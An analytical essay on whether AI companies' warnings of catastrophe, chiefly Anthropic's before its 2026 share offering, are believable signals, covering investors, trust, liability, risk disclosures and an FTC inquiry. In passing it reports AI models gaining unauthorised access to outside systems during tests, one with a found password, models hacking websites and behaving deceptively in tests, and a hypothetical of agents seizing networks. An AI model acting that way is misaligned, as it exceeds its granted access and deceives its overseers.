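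A company's warning of catastrophe may make its shares more attractive even to investors who believe it. Suppose an investor accepts a 10% chance of human extinction, which would make the shares worthless. To make up for this, the shares need to be worth only 11% more in the other 90% of cases. An investor who has just become convinced that the company is building the most powerful technology in history might easily raise their estimate by more than that.

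Extinction would destroy the value of every company, so the risk of it gives an investor no reason to buy a rival's shares instead. At most, it is a reason to spend the money now. A smaller disaster could hurt one company in particular. If an AI model caused a huge cyberattack and the government banned it, its developer's share price would fall and competitors might gain. Extinction warnings therefore seem especially unlikely to cost a company investment, and one that cared only about investors would rather discuss human extinction than an expensive accident with its current product.

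A warning can also help sales without making the product look powerful, by making buyers want a careful supplier. Ng describes companies that claim their own AI will be safe, unlike their competitors' dangerous products. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic's emphasis on safety reassures corporate buyers that its models are less risky than others (Gioino, 2026, *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*). A common criticism is that the company dwells on catastrophe while presenting itself as the solution (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). But it is probably a low rate of leaks and errors that reassures a bank's technology department, and a company could advertise that without mentioning extinction.

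Gioino thinks the strategy backfires because an AI company that boasts of its safety implies that AI is dangerous, just as an airline's boasts would remind people that planes crash. Airlines have long kept any hint of danger out of their advertising. She cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s they avoided pictures of mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and even maintenance work.

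The comparison to a crash fits a faulty chatbot better than it fits extinction. A nervous passenger can avoid a crash by taking the train, but cancelling a Claude subscription doesn't make a customer any safer from a rogue superintelligence. Even a customer who fully believes Amodei's warnings therefore has little selfish reason to leave, though some might leave in protest.

### Which companies issue warnings

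If alarm reliably sold AI, every company selling AI should be sounding it. Most of the largest technology companies have done the opposite.

| Company | Main business | What its leaders have said |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI models | Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence; in July 2026 he called the odds of extinction "very low" |
| Anthropic | AI models | Amodei gave a 25% chance in 2025 that things go "really, really badly" |
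| Google DeepMind | AI research within Google | Demis Hassabis signed the 2023 extinction statement |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving; the chief technology officer signed the extinction statement |
| Meta | Social media and advertising | Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid |
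| Amazon | Retail and cloud computing | Jeff Bezos said in 2018 that the idea of AI killing everyone was "overhyped" |
| Nvidia | Chips | Jensen Huang said in 2023 that AI was no different from a microwave oven and had never worried him |

Elon Musk is the main exception among the heads of large technology companies, having warned about extinction for more than a decade. Google's Sundar Pichai has also acknowledged the risk.

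Investors evidently don't need warnings of catastrophe to be enthusiastic about AI. Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, under a chief executive who compared AI to a kitchen appliance. Zuckerberg apparently thought such warnings were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want legislators to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

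The specialist labs may still gain from warnings that would hurt Microsoft or Amazon. Before the labs had much revenue, they needed investors who believed AI would transform the world. The big technology companies could pay for AI research out of existing profits, and they had more to lose from frightening the public. Some also own stakes in the labs, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic. If a lab's warnings raise its valuation, these companies share the gain without issuing warnings themselves.

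Another explanation is that people who already feared AI founded the labs. Seymour, a critic of the industry, notes that such fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015. Altman published his warning about superhuman AI that February, months before the company existed and years before it had a product to advertise. This is some evidence that the fear came before the business, though he was soon thinking about business too. At a conference the same year, he predicted that AI would probably end the world but that there would be "great companies" first, according to Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*.

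Following one company over time avoids some of the problems of comparing a lab with a retailer. Altman's statements about extinction became milder as OpenAI grew. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman and Amodei have also softened their warnings about unemployment. Amodei had predicted that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs, but as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares, he began saying that AI multiplies people's output. This suggests that the executives did not think every kind of alarm attracted investors, though they may have changed their minds about jobs.

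Amodei did not go quiet about catastrophe in the same way. He called for an industry-wide slowdown in September 2026, two months before Anthropic's shares began trading. A company that believed its warnings might do this, but so might one that thought warning of unemployment made people hate it while warning of extinction made it look important. The comparison across companies is evidence against the idea that technology companies routinely use alarm to sell their products, but it doesn't show much about whether alarm helps Anthropic's business.

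### Who is to blame for public distrust

Polls show that many Americans distrust AI. In August 2026, The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reported a CNBC Generation Lab survey of people aged 18 to 34. More than three in four did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI. About 70% distrusted Altman, and about as many distrusted Zuckerberg. The Pew Research Center found that more than half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

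Zuckerberg has dismissed extinction fears, yet young people distrust him about as much as they distrust Altman, so avoiding warnings hasn't made him popular. But their distrust may stem from the social networks he runs, which many people blame for harming teenagers. In the week of the report, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle a lawsuit over such harm. To isolate the effect of warnings, a pollster would need to ask about someone with no such history and no record of warnings, and few AI executives fit that description.

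The investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei's warnings for public hostility to AI that August. He wrote on X that Amodei had "lost the argument" on regulation and should become "a more positive advocate for his own industry", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist* (2026).

Amodei denied that he or any other AI leader was the main cause. He said that people distrust companies, governments and the technology industry for reasons that "go back decades" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He wrote that an advertising campaign about curing cancer would only make them more suspicious, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their promises, and described his own messages as about equally balanced between risks and benefits.

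Some of the polling supports him. Gioino cites a Gallup survey in which trust in businesses' use of AI had fallen after two years of gains. AI leaders were already warning of extinction in 2023, so their warnings alone can't easily explain why trust first rose and then fell. The protests against data centres are also mostly about things other than the warnings. Local opposition blocked or delayed $130 billion of projects in the first quarter of 2026, according to the monitoring group Data Center Watch. Emily Wurth of the campaign group Food and Water Watch said that people objected to water use, rising utility bills and the loss of farmland. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* attributes the hostility to the burdens that AI places on other people.

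But Amodei denied only that the warnings were the *primary* cause, so they may still have made matters worse. In Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments, headlines about catastrophic AI risk made participants more worried about catastrophe. Someone who already resents a data centre near home may resent it more after hearing that AI could kill everyone. The polls don't separate these influences, and they predate Coxon's resignation, which brought the extinction estimates to a mass audience.

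Amodei concluded that, for public trust, honesty about risk is "no worse than, and may in fact be better than" ignoring it. If so, Anthropic loses no trust by issuing warnings, and neither would a company that didn't believe them, so their effect on trust is no evidence of sincerity. Baker, who wanted the warnings to stop, made the better case that they are costly signals.

Even if Baker is right that Amodei was hurting his own industry, other companies may bear most of the cost. For example, a warning might cost the whole AI industry 100 in lost sales and cancelled data centres, with Anthropic bearing 20 of that. If the warning also brings Anthropic 30 in business from customers who want a careful supplier, the company comes out 10 ahead while its competitors lose 80. The harm to the industry would then be no evidence that Amodei believed what he said.

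Anthropic expected public hostility to AI to matter to shareholders. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*, CNBC reported in August that the company's prospectus would list this hostility as a key risk. SpaceX's prospectus from earlier in the year apparently contained nothing comparable, although AI was arguably SpaceX's main source of future revenue.

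### What happens to trust and sales after a warning

Distrust doesn't always keep people from buying. More than three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac they trust AI only rarely or sometimes, but the number using it has continued to rise. Anthropic's revenue has risen much faster. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that its annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in August, partly because of strong demand for its coding tools. Jacobin's claim that doom talk "hasn't hurt business" is fair if it means that the business is growing fast. But the business may have grown even faster without the warnings, or the warnings may have sped up its growth.

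Researchers could test whether catastrophe warnings attract customers or drive them away by showing an AI company's warning to a random half of a large group of potential customers, then comparing how many in each half buy a subscription. No published experiment of this kind is known. The closest is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), which tested warnings about sycophancy, a much more ordinary fault.

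Participants in that experiment discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters its users and agrees with them too readily. Some saw no label, and the rest saw a label disclosing that they were talking to an AI, that the AI was sycophantic, or that it was sycophantic and what effect this could have. The plain AI label made no detectable difference. The two labels about sycophancy lowered participants' trust in the chatbot and their stated likelihood of using it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations.

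These effects are small. If we picked one participant at random from those who saw a sycophancy label and one from those who saw no label, the one who saw the label would be less likely to return about 53 or 54 times out of 100, compared with 50 if the labels had no effect. The researchers had decided in advance that the smallest effect worth caring about was 0.15 standard deviations, and most of the results were at or below that. The labels also had little effect on how much participants followed the chatbot's advice.

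If a warning about a fault in the conversation users are having puts off so few of them, a warning about a distant superintelligence may put off even fewer. But extinction is much more serious than flattery, and a chief executive's statement carries more authority than a label. The participants also only reported what they intended to do, without having to spend or give up any money. The experiment is therefore a reason not to assume that warnings are costly, but it can't be used to estimate how much Amodei's warnings cost Anthropic.

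### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 might seem to be the missing test of whether warnings drive investors away. Its leaders had warned of catastrophe for years, and that September its staff had put the chance of human extinction above 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the company raised $81.3 billion, beating SpaceX's June record of $75 billion.

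Anthropic had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share, but on 18 November set the price at $83 (Inquisitr, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*). The first trade the next day was at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The price fell to about $97 within half an hour. It closed at $97.17, on a day when the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*).

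News reports published within about a day of each other gave valuations of $1.5 trillion, $1.75 trillion and $2 trillion. These are consistent, because dividing each by the share price at the time gives about 18 billion shares. The table uses that share count to fill in the planned range.

| | Price per share | Value of the company | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the planned range | $70 | $1.26 trillion | −16% |
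| Top of the planned range | $78 | $1.40 trillion | −6% |
| Offer price | $83 | $1.5 trillion | – |
| First trade | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion | +34% |
| End of the first day | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion | +17% |

Anthropic's offer price was above the planned range and valued the company at 55% more than the $965 billion of its May funding round, which could suggest that warnings attract investors. But that valuation was a quarter below the $2 trillion that Axios had reported as possible in September, so it could also be cited as evidence of the opposite. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the warnings.

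A weak stock market is an obvious alternative explanation for the fall from $2 trillion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that US indexes were at seven-month lows when Anthropic began trading. Growing sales could account for the whole rise since May. Investors then valued Anthropic at about 20 times its annualized revenue. At that multiple, it would have needed annualized revenue of $73 billion to be worth $1.5 trillion in November, and it had already reached $65 billion in August.

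The 17% rise on the first day is the difference between the price that Anthropic and its banks chose and the price that buyers in the market were willing to pay, not a reaction to any warning either. Increases of that size are common in share offerings. The rise suggests that Anthropic could have charged more. At the closing price, the shares it sold for $81.3 billion would have brought in about $14 billion more.

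Measuring the warnings' effect would require comparing Anthropic's share sale with one by an identical company whose leaders had never mentioned extinction. SpaceX is not a suitable comparison because it also builds rockets, it went public five months earlier, and its chief executive has put the risk of AI catastrophe as high as 20%. Without a proper comparison, even a large effect could easily go unnoticed. If the warnings had lowered Anthropic's offer price by 5%, they would have cost its shareholders about $75 billion, but the difference would have been only $4 a share, half the width of the company's announced price range.

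Anthropic's pitch to investors is slightly more informative than the price they paid. In the video for its roadshow, the series of presentations a company gives before selling shares, Amodei spoke of creating "an age of miracles" in which humanity solves ancient problems. He also said that the company had to manage the risks carefully. If Anthropic regarded danger as its best sales pitch, the video would probably have included more of it. But according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, up to 20% of the shares were set aside for ordinary investors, many of whom had presumably heard the warnings already.

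Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, economists can compare how their price moves after a new warning with how the shares of similar companies move. They will need to choose their cases carefully. Coxon's resignation came within weeks of OpenAI's launch of its GPT-6 Astra model and OpenAI's solution of one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If the labs' shares had been trading then, any of these events could have caused a jump in their prices. Investors have also known Amodei's views for years, so a warning that merely repeats them should hardly move the price now, even if those views affected investors when they were new.

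### Warnings as recruitment

Warnings may help a company recruit employees more than they help it win customers. Researchers who fear AI want to work for people who take the danger seriously, and few researchers are good enough to build or control the most capable models. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that put safety first, and Jan Leike left OpenAI to join them in 2024. A lab whose chief executive dismissed the risk of extinction would find it hard to hire such people, though it might appeal to engineers who are tired of hearing about that risk.

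A company that didn't believe its warnings could use them to attract the same researchers. But employees, unlike customers, soon see how the company behaves. They attend its meetings, know how much computing power the safety teams get, and can resign in public if they feel deceived. Suppose that attracting these researchers is worth 20 to a company and an angry public resignation costs it 60. If the chance of such a resignation is 10% at a company that believes its warnings and 50% at one that doesn't, the expected costs are 6 and 30, so only the company that believes its warnings gains by recruiting this way. Using warnings to recruit can therefore cost a company more if it doesn't believe them, which probably isn't true of using them to attract investors.

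Leike's departure is an example of this harm, because he said publicly that OpenAI had not kept its word to his safety team. Coxon's departure is harder to classify, because he condemned Anthropic's conduct but vouched for the sincerity of the people building AI.

Money makes employees less likely to speak out. Anthropic's staff own shares that may now be worth a great deal, which gives them a reason to stay and to avoid harming the company. The money also attracts applicants who have no particular fear of AI, so by 2026 the leading labs probably had little need to warn of extinction to fill vacancies. The July 2026 letter about pacing AI development suggests that concern is widespread among the labs' employees, but it doesn't show whether the labs' warnings attracted people who were already worried or whether employees became worried by working on the models.

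## Whether warnings create legal liability or protect against it

A company pays nothing to publish a catastrophe warning, but it may pay later if someone sues and quotes the warning in court. Disclosing a danger can also protect the company, because people find it harder to sue over a risk they knew about. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the person suing was hurt by the technology or lost money as an investor.

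### How a plaintiff could use a warning

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, a patient dies, and the family sues the developer for negligence. The family must show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the death.

A plaintiff's lawyers would first need to get the warning before the jury. The federal hearsay rule doesn't exclude an opposing party's own statements, or statements its employees made about their work while still employed. Evan Hubinger's post could therefore probably be used against Anthropic, since alignment is his job. Samuel Marks's post might be usable too, even though he noted that he was writing for himself. Jacob Coxon had already resigned when he posted, so his post probably wouldn't qualify for this exemption.

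The warning could then help show that the harm was foreseeable. Companies are generally liable only for the kinds of harm a reasonable company would have expected. A developer that had said its models could break into important computer systems would struggle to argue that the hospital attack was unforeseeable. A warning about human extinction would help the family much less, because an attack on one hospital is a different kind of harm.

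The warning is also relevant to whether the developer took reasonable precautions. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose another month of testing would have cost $200 million and halved the chance of a $50 billion cyberattack. If that chance was 1%, the testing would have prevented $250 million of harm on average, so skipping it was negligent. If the chance was 0.1%, the testing would have prevented $25 million, and skipping it was reasonable. The developer will argue for the lower probability at trial, which is difficult if its chief executive has publicly given a higher one.

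Finally, the family might ask for punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. The rules vary by state, but courts generally require malice or conscious disregard of a serious danger. A developer that announced the danger can't easily deny knowing about it. The family would still have to prove that the developer disregarded it, and a developer that had tested its model for months could cite the same warning as evidence that it took the danger seriously.

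Some activities are so dangerous that the law holds people liable for the resulting harm even if they were careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues for treating frontier AI development similarly. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence would support Weil's argument, because it implies that no amount of care is currently enough. Hubinger's remark that current models pose little risk would help the defence.

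### Cases that quote AI companies' own words

The Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing the company of trying to win the AI race "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". The ten counts include negligence, gross negligence, failure to warn and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. But the harms the state describes include suicides, violent rampages and children's addiction to the chatbot, so the danger OpenAI allegedly knew about is not mainly extinction.

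Florida used catastrophe warnings from the AI industry as evidence on 28 September, when it asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing its technology further without safeguards approved by a third party. According to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which reproduces a report by Ars Technica, the state quoted the warning about losing control of AI that Paul Christiano gave on joining OpenAI's board. It also cited an essay by OpenAI and an open letter from 1,300 AI industry employees, which both supported enforced slowdowns if necessary. Florida's attorney general says OpenAI has admitted that it can't regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

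A general warning is more useful in a request like this than in a claim for damages, because the state is trying to prevent harm that hasn't happened yet. An order to stop development could also cost OpenAI far more than compensating one family. However, Florida also relied on incidents that had already happened, including the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and attempts by AI models to get into Australian and American government servers. A judge might find those incidents persuasive even without a forecast of catastrophe.

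Opponents can quote a warning long after its author made it. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident explains why they are suing in federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company demonstrates adequate safety measures. The essay cites Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world.

Reassurances can also lead to lawsuits. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading users about how safe its chatbot was (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A company is especially exposed if it warns legislators about a danger but tells customers not to worry about it, because the warning suggests that the company knew the reassurance was false.

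### Which type of company has more to lose in court

Legal risk makes a warning believable only if warning costs a company more when it doesn't believe in the danger than when it does, and the opposite may be true. Suppose a public warning would add $20 billion to the damages a company owed after a serious AI accident. A company that puts the chance of such an accident at 5% would expect its warning to cost $1 billion, while one that puts the chance at 0.1% would expect a cost of only $20 million.

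The believing company would probably take more precautions, making both an accident and punitive damages less likely. But even if those precautions cut the warning's expected cost by nine-tenths, to $100 million, it would still be five times what the warning would cost the disbelieving company. Lawsuits about ordinary harms, like Florida's original complaint, don't help distinguish the two types either, because lawyers can quote a warning whether or not the company believed it.

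One legal risk does fall mainly on companies that don't believe their own warnings. Plaintiffs can usually demand a company's internal emails, and if such a company is accused of consciously disregarding a danger, it might have to argue that it never thought the danger was real. That defense could reduce the damages, but it would reveal that the company had misled everyone who took its warnings seriously. The size of this risk depends on how likely someone is to sue and find the relevant emails.

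### Losses that no court can recover

If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to sue. Even a smaller catastrophe could cause more damage than a company can pay for. If an AI company worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's value at its offer price, caused $10 trillion of damage, its victims could recover at most 15%. They would probably get much less, because the disaster would also destroy most of the company's value.

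Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate, so he proposes making companies pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion disaster and a 1% chance of a smaller accident that does $10 million of damage. The expected loss from the disaster is $10 million. To make the developer bear all of it, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened.

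That is 100 times the compensation for the accident itself. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, which suggests a limit of about $90 million in this example. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that current law greatly restricts punitive damages and requires victims to prove negligence. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, his wider proposal adds liability without negligence and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

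If courts adopted Weil's approach, warnings could cost companies much more. A court would need to estimate the chance of the uncompensated disaster, and the company's own published estimate would be obvious evidence. Doubling that estimate could double the punitive damages, so a company would have good reason not to exaggerate it for publicity.

Legal scholars disagree about how large a role lawsuits should play in governing AI. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that they should have the leading role. Under current law, the worse the predicted catastrophe, the smaller the share of the damage a company can expect to pay for.

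Insurance doesn't fill this gap. Anthropic's October 2026 filing says that any single insurer, and potentially the whole industry, may lack "sufficient capacity" to cover a catastrophic AI incident, Nolan reports. Outside evidence supports this. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI couldn't buy as much cover as it might need for lawsuits. It also says that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and that businesses are adopting AI much faster.

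Better insurance could make AI companies' statements about danger more believable. An insurer may refuse to pay if a customer hid a known risk, but a customer who exaggerates the risk pays a higher premium. An AI company would therefore have reasons not to understate or exaggerate its risks to its insurer. This only works for disasters that insurers are willing to cover, which currently excludes the worst catastrophes AI companies warn about.

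### When a warning protects the company

Manufacturers have a duty to warn users about dangers that aren't obvious. A warning about extinction does little to meet that duty, because users can't learn from it how to avoid harm. For example, a parent deciding whether a child should use ChatGPT needs to know how it responds to a suicidal teenager, which an extinction warning doesn't cover. The warning also usually wouldn't defeat a claim by a bystander who never used the product, or excuse a design that the company could reasonably have made safer.

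A warning gives a company more protection against lawsuits by its investors. US rules require a company selling shares to describe the important risks of investing in it, under the heading "risk factors". Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers recover losses if the offering document misstated an important fact, or left out one that the rules required or that investors needed to avoid being misled by the rest. The company is liable even if the mistake was honest.

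Leaving out a risk can therefore be very expensive. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83. If it had concealed a danger that later drove the price down to $43, buyers could have claimed up to $40 a share, or about $39 billion. Even if the chance of such a claim was 1 in 10,000, a sentence of warning that prevented it would be worth almost $4 million. A company would have good reason to include that sentence even if it thought AI posed no risk of extinction.

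Warnings can also protect companies from lawsuits over optimistic forecasts. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour from many such lawsuits for forecasts that come with meaningful cautions, but it excluded initial public offerings. A company going public has to rely on an older doctrine, under which judges dismiss claims about a forecast that "bespeaks caution". In 1993 a federal appeals court used this doctrine to reject claims by people who had bought bonds in Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The prospectus had expressed a belief that the casino would earn enough to repay them, but had also described in detail why the casino might not.

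The cautions have to be specific, and they don't excuse false statements about the present or past. Courts have also found that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. That is probably why Anthropic wrote in its filing that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

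### What Anthropic told investors about extinction

Anthropic's risk factors were unusually long. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares their word count with those of other technology companies, and *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts their pages.

| Company | Words of risk factors | Pages of risk factors | Share of the filing |
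|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 69,800 | 93 of 335 | 28% |
| Quantinuum | 50,400 | – | – |
| SpaceX | – | 38 of more than 250 | Under 16% |
| Meta | 15,600 | – | – |

The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence of how much the company fears a catastrophe. Quantinuum makes quantum computers, which hardly anyone expects to end humanity, and its risk section was almost three-quarters as long. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary business problems, such as its spending on computing power and its reliance on a few large customers. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the section barely covers risks to everyone else, but the filing's legal purpose is to inform investors.

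The best-known passage says that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. The sentence has 61 words, less than a thousandth of the section's total, and gives no probability. The statement would be true even if nobody on Anthropic's board shared those concerns, because Hubinger and others had already raised them.

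Anthropic's S-1 does not state the company's own belief about extinction risk. Writing "We believe that AI could kill everyone" would have been a stronger signal, because the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a statement of opinion in an offering document can be false if the company doesn't hold that opinion. A sincere belief would pass this test even if it turned out to be wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, criticises the filing for mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks it considerably downplays the danger.

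Leaving extinction out of the filing was also a legal risk for Anthropic, whatever its directors believed, because Hubinger and Dario Amodei had spoken about it so openly. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) pointed out the day after Coxon's resignation that a filing in Hubinger's terms would help plaintiffs, while a milder one would contradict a senior employee.

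But the law evidently doesn't require every AI company to mention extinction. Mills writes that Anthropic is the first company in modern history to go to such extremes in its risk factors. If so, those of SpaceX, which had gone public in June, were less extreme, despite Elon Musk's public warnings. Before any of these filings, the securities lawyer Meredith Ervine (2026), in *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?*, searched for similar warnings and found companies saying only that controversial AI products might harm their reputations.

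Azeem Azhar had called the inclusion of extinction risk in the filing the best test of Anthropic's sincerity, and Anthropic did include it. Its staff had already talked about extinction publicly, however, which gave its lawyers more reason to insist on including it. Suppose that, among companies whose staff had made such statements, 95% of those that feared a catastrophe would include a sentence like Anthropic's, and 70% of those that didn't would too. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.4, so someone who had thought there was a 50% chance that Anthropic was sincere should now think it about 58%. The same sentence would have been much stronger evidence if Anthropic's staff had never mentioned extinction.

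The filing also describes past events. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and that one gained administrator access with a password it had found. Anthropic also says its most capable models have shown abilities that could help people develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. These statements are more informative than the sentence about extinction, because they would be false if the events hadn't happened or the models lacked those abilities.

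However, Section 11 punishes understating a danger much more than exaggerating one. Investors lose money when a hidden danger emerges, but they have little to sue over if a disclosed danger never does. The threat of a lawsuit therefore adds more credibility to the filing's reassurances than to its warnings. For example, Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models in those incidents pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. That statement could be expensive for Anthropic if it were false, so readers have more reason to trust it in the filing than in an advertisement.

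Disclosing dangers to investors may also increase the risk of other lawsuits. A family suing over an attack on a hospital could quote Anthropic's admission that its safeguards "are incomplete". The company evidently accepted that risk, though omitting the admission would have exposed it to shareholder claims.

### Whether investors learn anything from risk factors

Research, mostly on annual reports rather than share offerings, suggests that risk factors are more than boilerplate. In 2014 John Campbell and four colleagues found that companies facing greater risks disclosed more risks, and that share prices reflected the information. But in 2019 Anne Beatty, Lin Cheng and Haiwen Zhang reported that markets had reacted less to these disclosures since the 2008 financial crisis. One explanation is that companies worried about lawsuits had started listing less important risks.

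Specific risk factors seem to be more useful to investors. In a 2016 study, Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured how often risk factors included details such as names, dates and amounts of money, and found that markets reacted more strongly when there were more of them. By that standard, Anthropic's account of its cybersecurity incidents should inform investors more than its sentence about extinction.

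Changes in wording can be revealing too. *Lazy Prices*, a 2020 study by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, found that companies that substantially rewrote their regular reports tended to have worse share returns afterwards, and that changes to the risk factors were especially informative about future returns. Lawyers often copy last year's text, so a change suggests someone had a reason to make it. If Anthropic's first annual report puts a probability on extinction, or drops the subject, the change may reveal more than the original sentence did.

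### What the Federal Trade Commission is investigating

On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The commission focused on possible violations of consumer-protection law, after incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests.

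According to the reports, the investigation is mainly about incidents and the measures meant to prevent them. The request for marketing materials suggests that the commission may also examine what the companies promised about safety. Nothing in the reports indicates that it is investigating catastrophe warnings.

The commission can act against conduct that is unfair or deceptive to consumers. A company is more likely to deceive customers by calling a model safe than by calling it dangerous, so this law gives companies little reason to avoid warnings. An insincere warning could also be deceptive, for example if a company invented a danger to sell protection against it. But the commission would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that affected their choices, which would be difficult for a forecast about superintelligence.

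On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its filing, the commission demanded testimony from its executives. Curi (2026) wrote in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that this appeared to confirm Anthropic's claim that the government was singling it out. But a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, and OpenAI had received the same kind of request for documents earlier that month. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. The known demands concern what Anthropic's models did and how it protected people, so it would probably face much the same investigation even if its leaders had never mentioned extinction.

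## Which warnings and actions would be hard to fake

Governments, customers, investors and courts don't reliably punish insincere warnings more than sincere ones, so a listener has to judge each warning or action on its own details. It helps to ask whether the warning or action would hurt a company more if the company didn't believe its own warnings, whether outsiders can check it, whether the company could reverse it without anyone noticing, and whether it also brings commercial gain.

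The question about cost restates the separating condition, and the other three matter because they affect the cost of faking. Suppose a company says it has halted a risky project. A real halt would cost 60, and being believed is worth 40. A company that thinks the risk is imaginary won't really halt, but it might announce a halt and continue in secret. If the chance of exposure is 30% and exposure would cost 100, pretending costs 30 on average and the company gains 10. If inspectors raise the chance of exposure to 80%, pretending costs 80 on average, and the company does better to say nothing. A company that fears the risk and values the added safety at 30 would halt in both cases, because its net cost is 30, less than the 40 it gains from being believed.

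A halt can stop being a reliable sign of worry if it also benefits the company commercially. If halting saved 25 in engineering costs, a real halt would cost the unworried company only 35, so it would halt to gain the 40. Even perfect inspectors could then confirm only that the halt was real, not why the company did it.

### Probabilities, predictions and admissions

Stating a probability, such as Dario Amodei's 25% or Evan Hubinger's 10%, requires no sacrifice, and nobody can look up the true figure. Such numbers would be hard to make informative even if the public punished failed forecasts. In the table's hypothetical example, a speaker loses 10 units of reputation if a predicted event doesn't happen. The probabilities are invented, except for the 10%, which is roughly Hubinger's.

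| Prediction | Sincere speaker's probability | Insincere speaker's probability | Expected loss if sincere | Expected loss if insincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction within ten years | 10% | 0.1% | 9.0 | 9.99 |
| AI agents seize the internet within a year | 40% | 2% | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| AI agents seize a sealed test network within a year | 90% | 30% | 1.0 | 7.0 |

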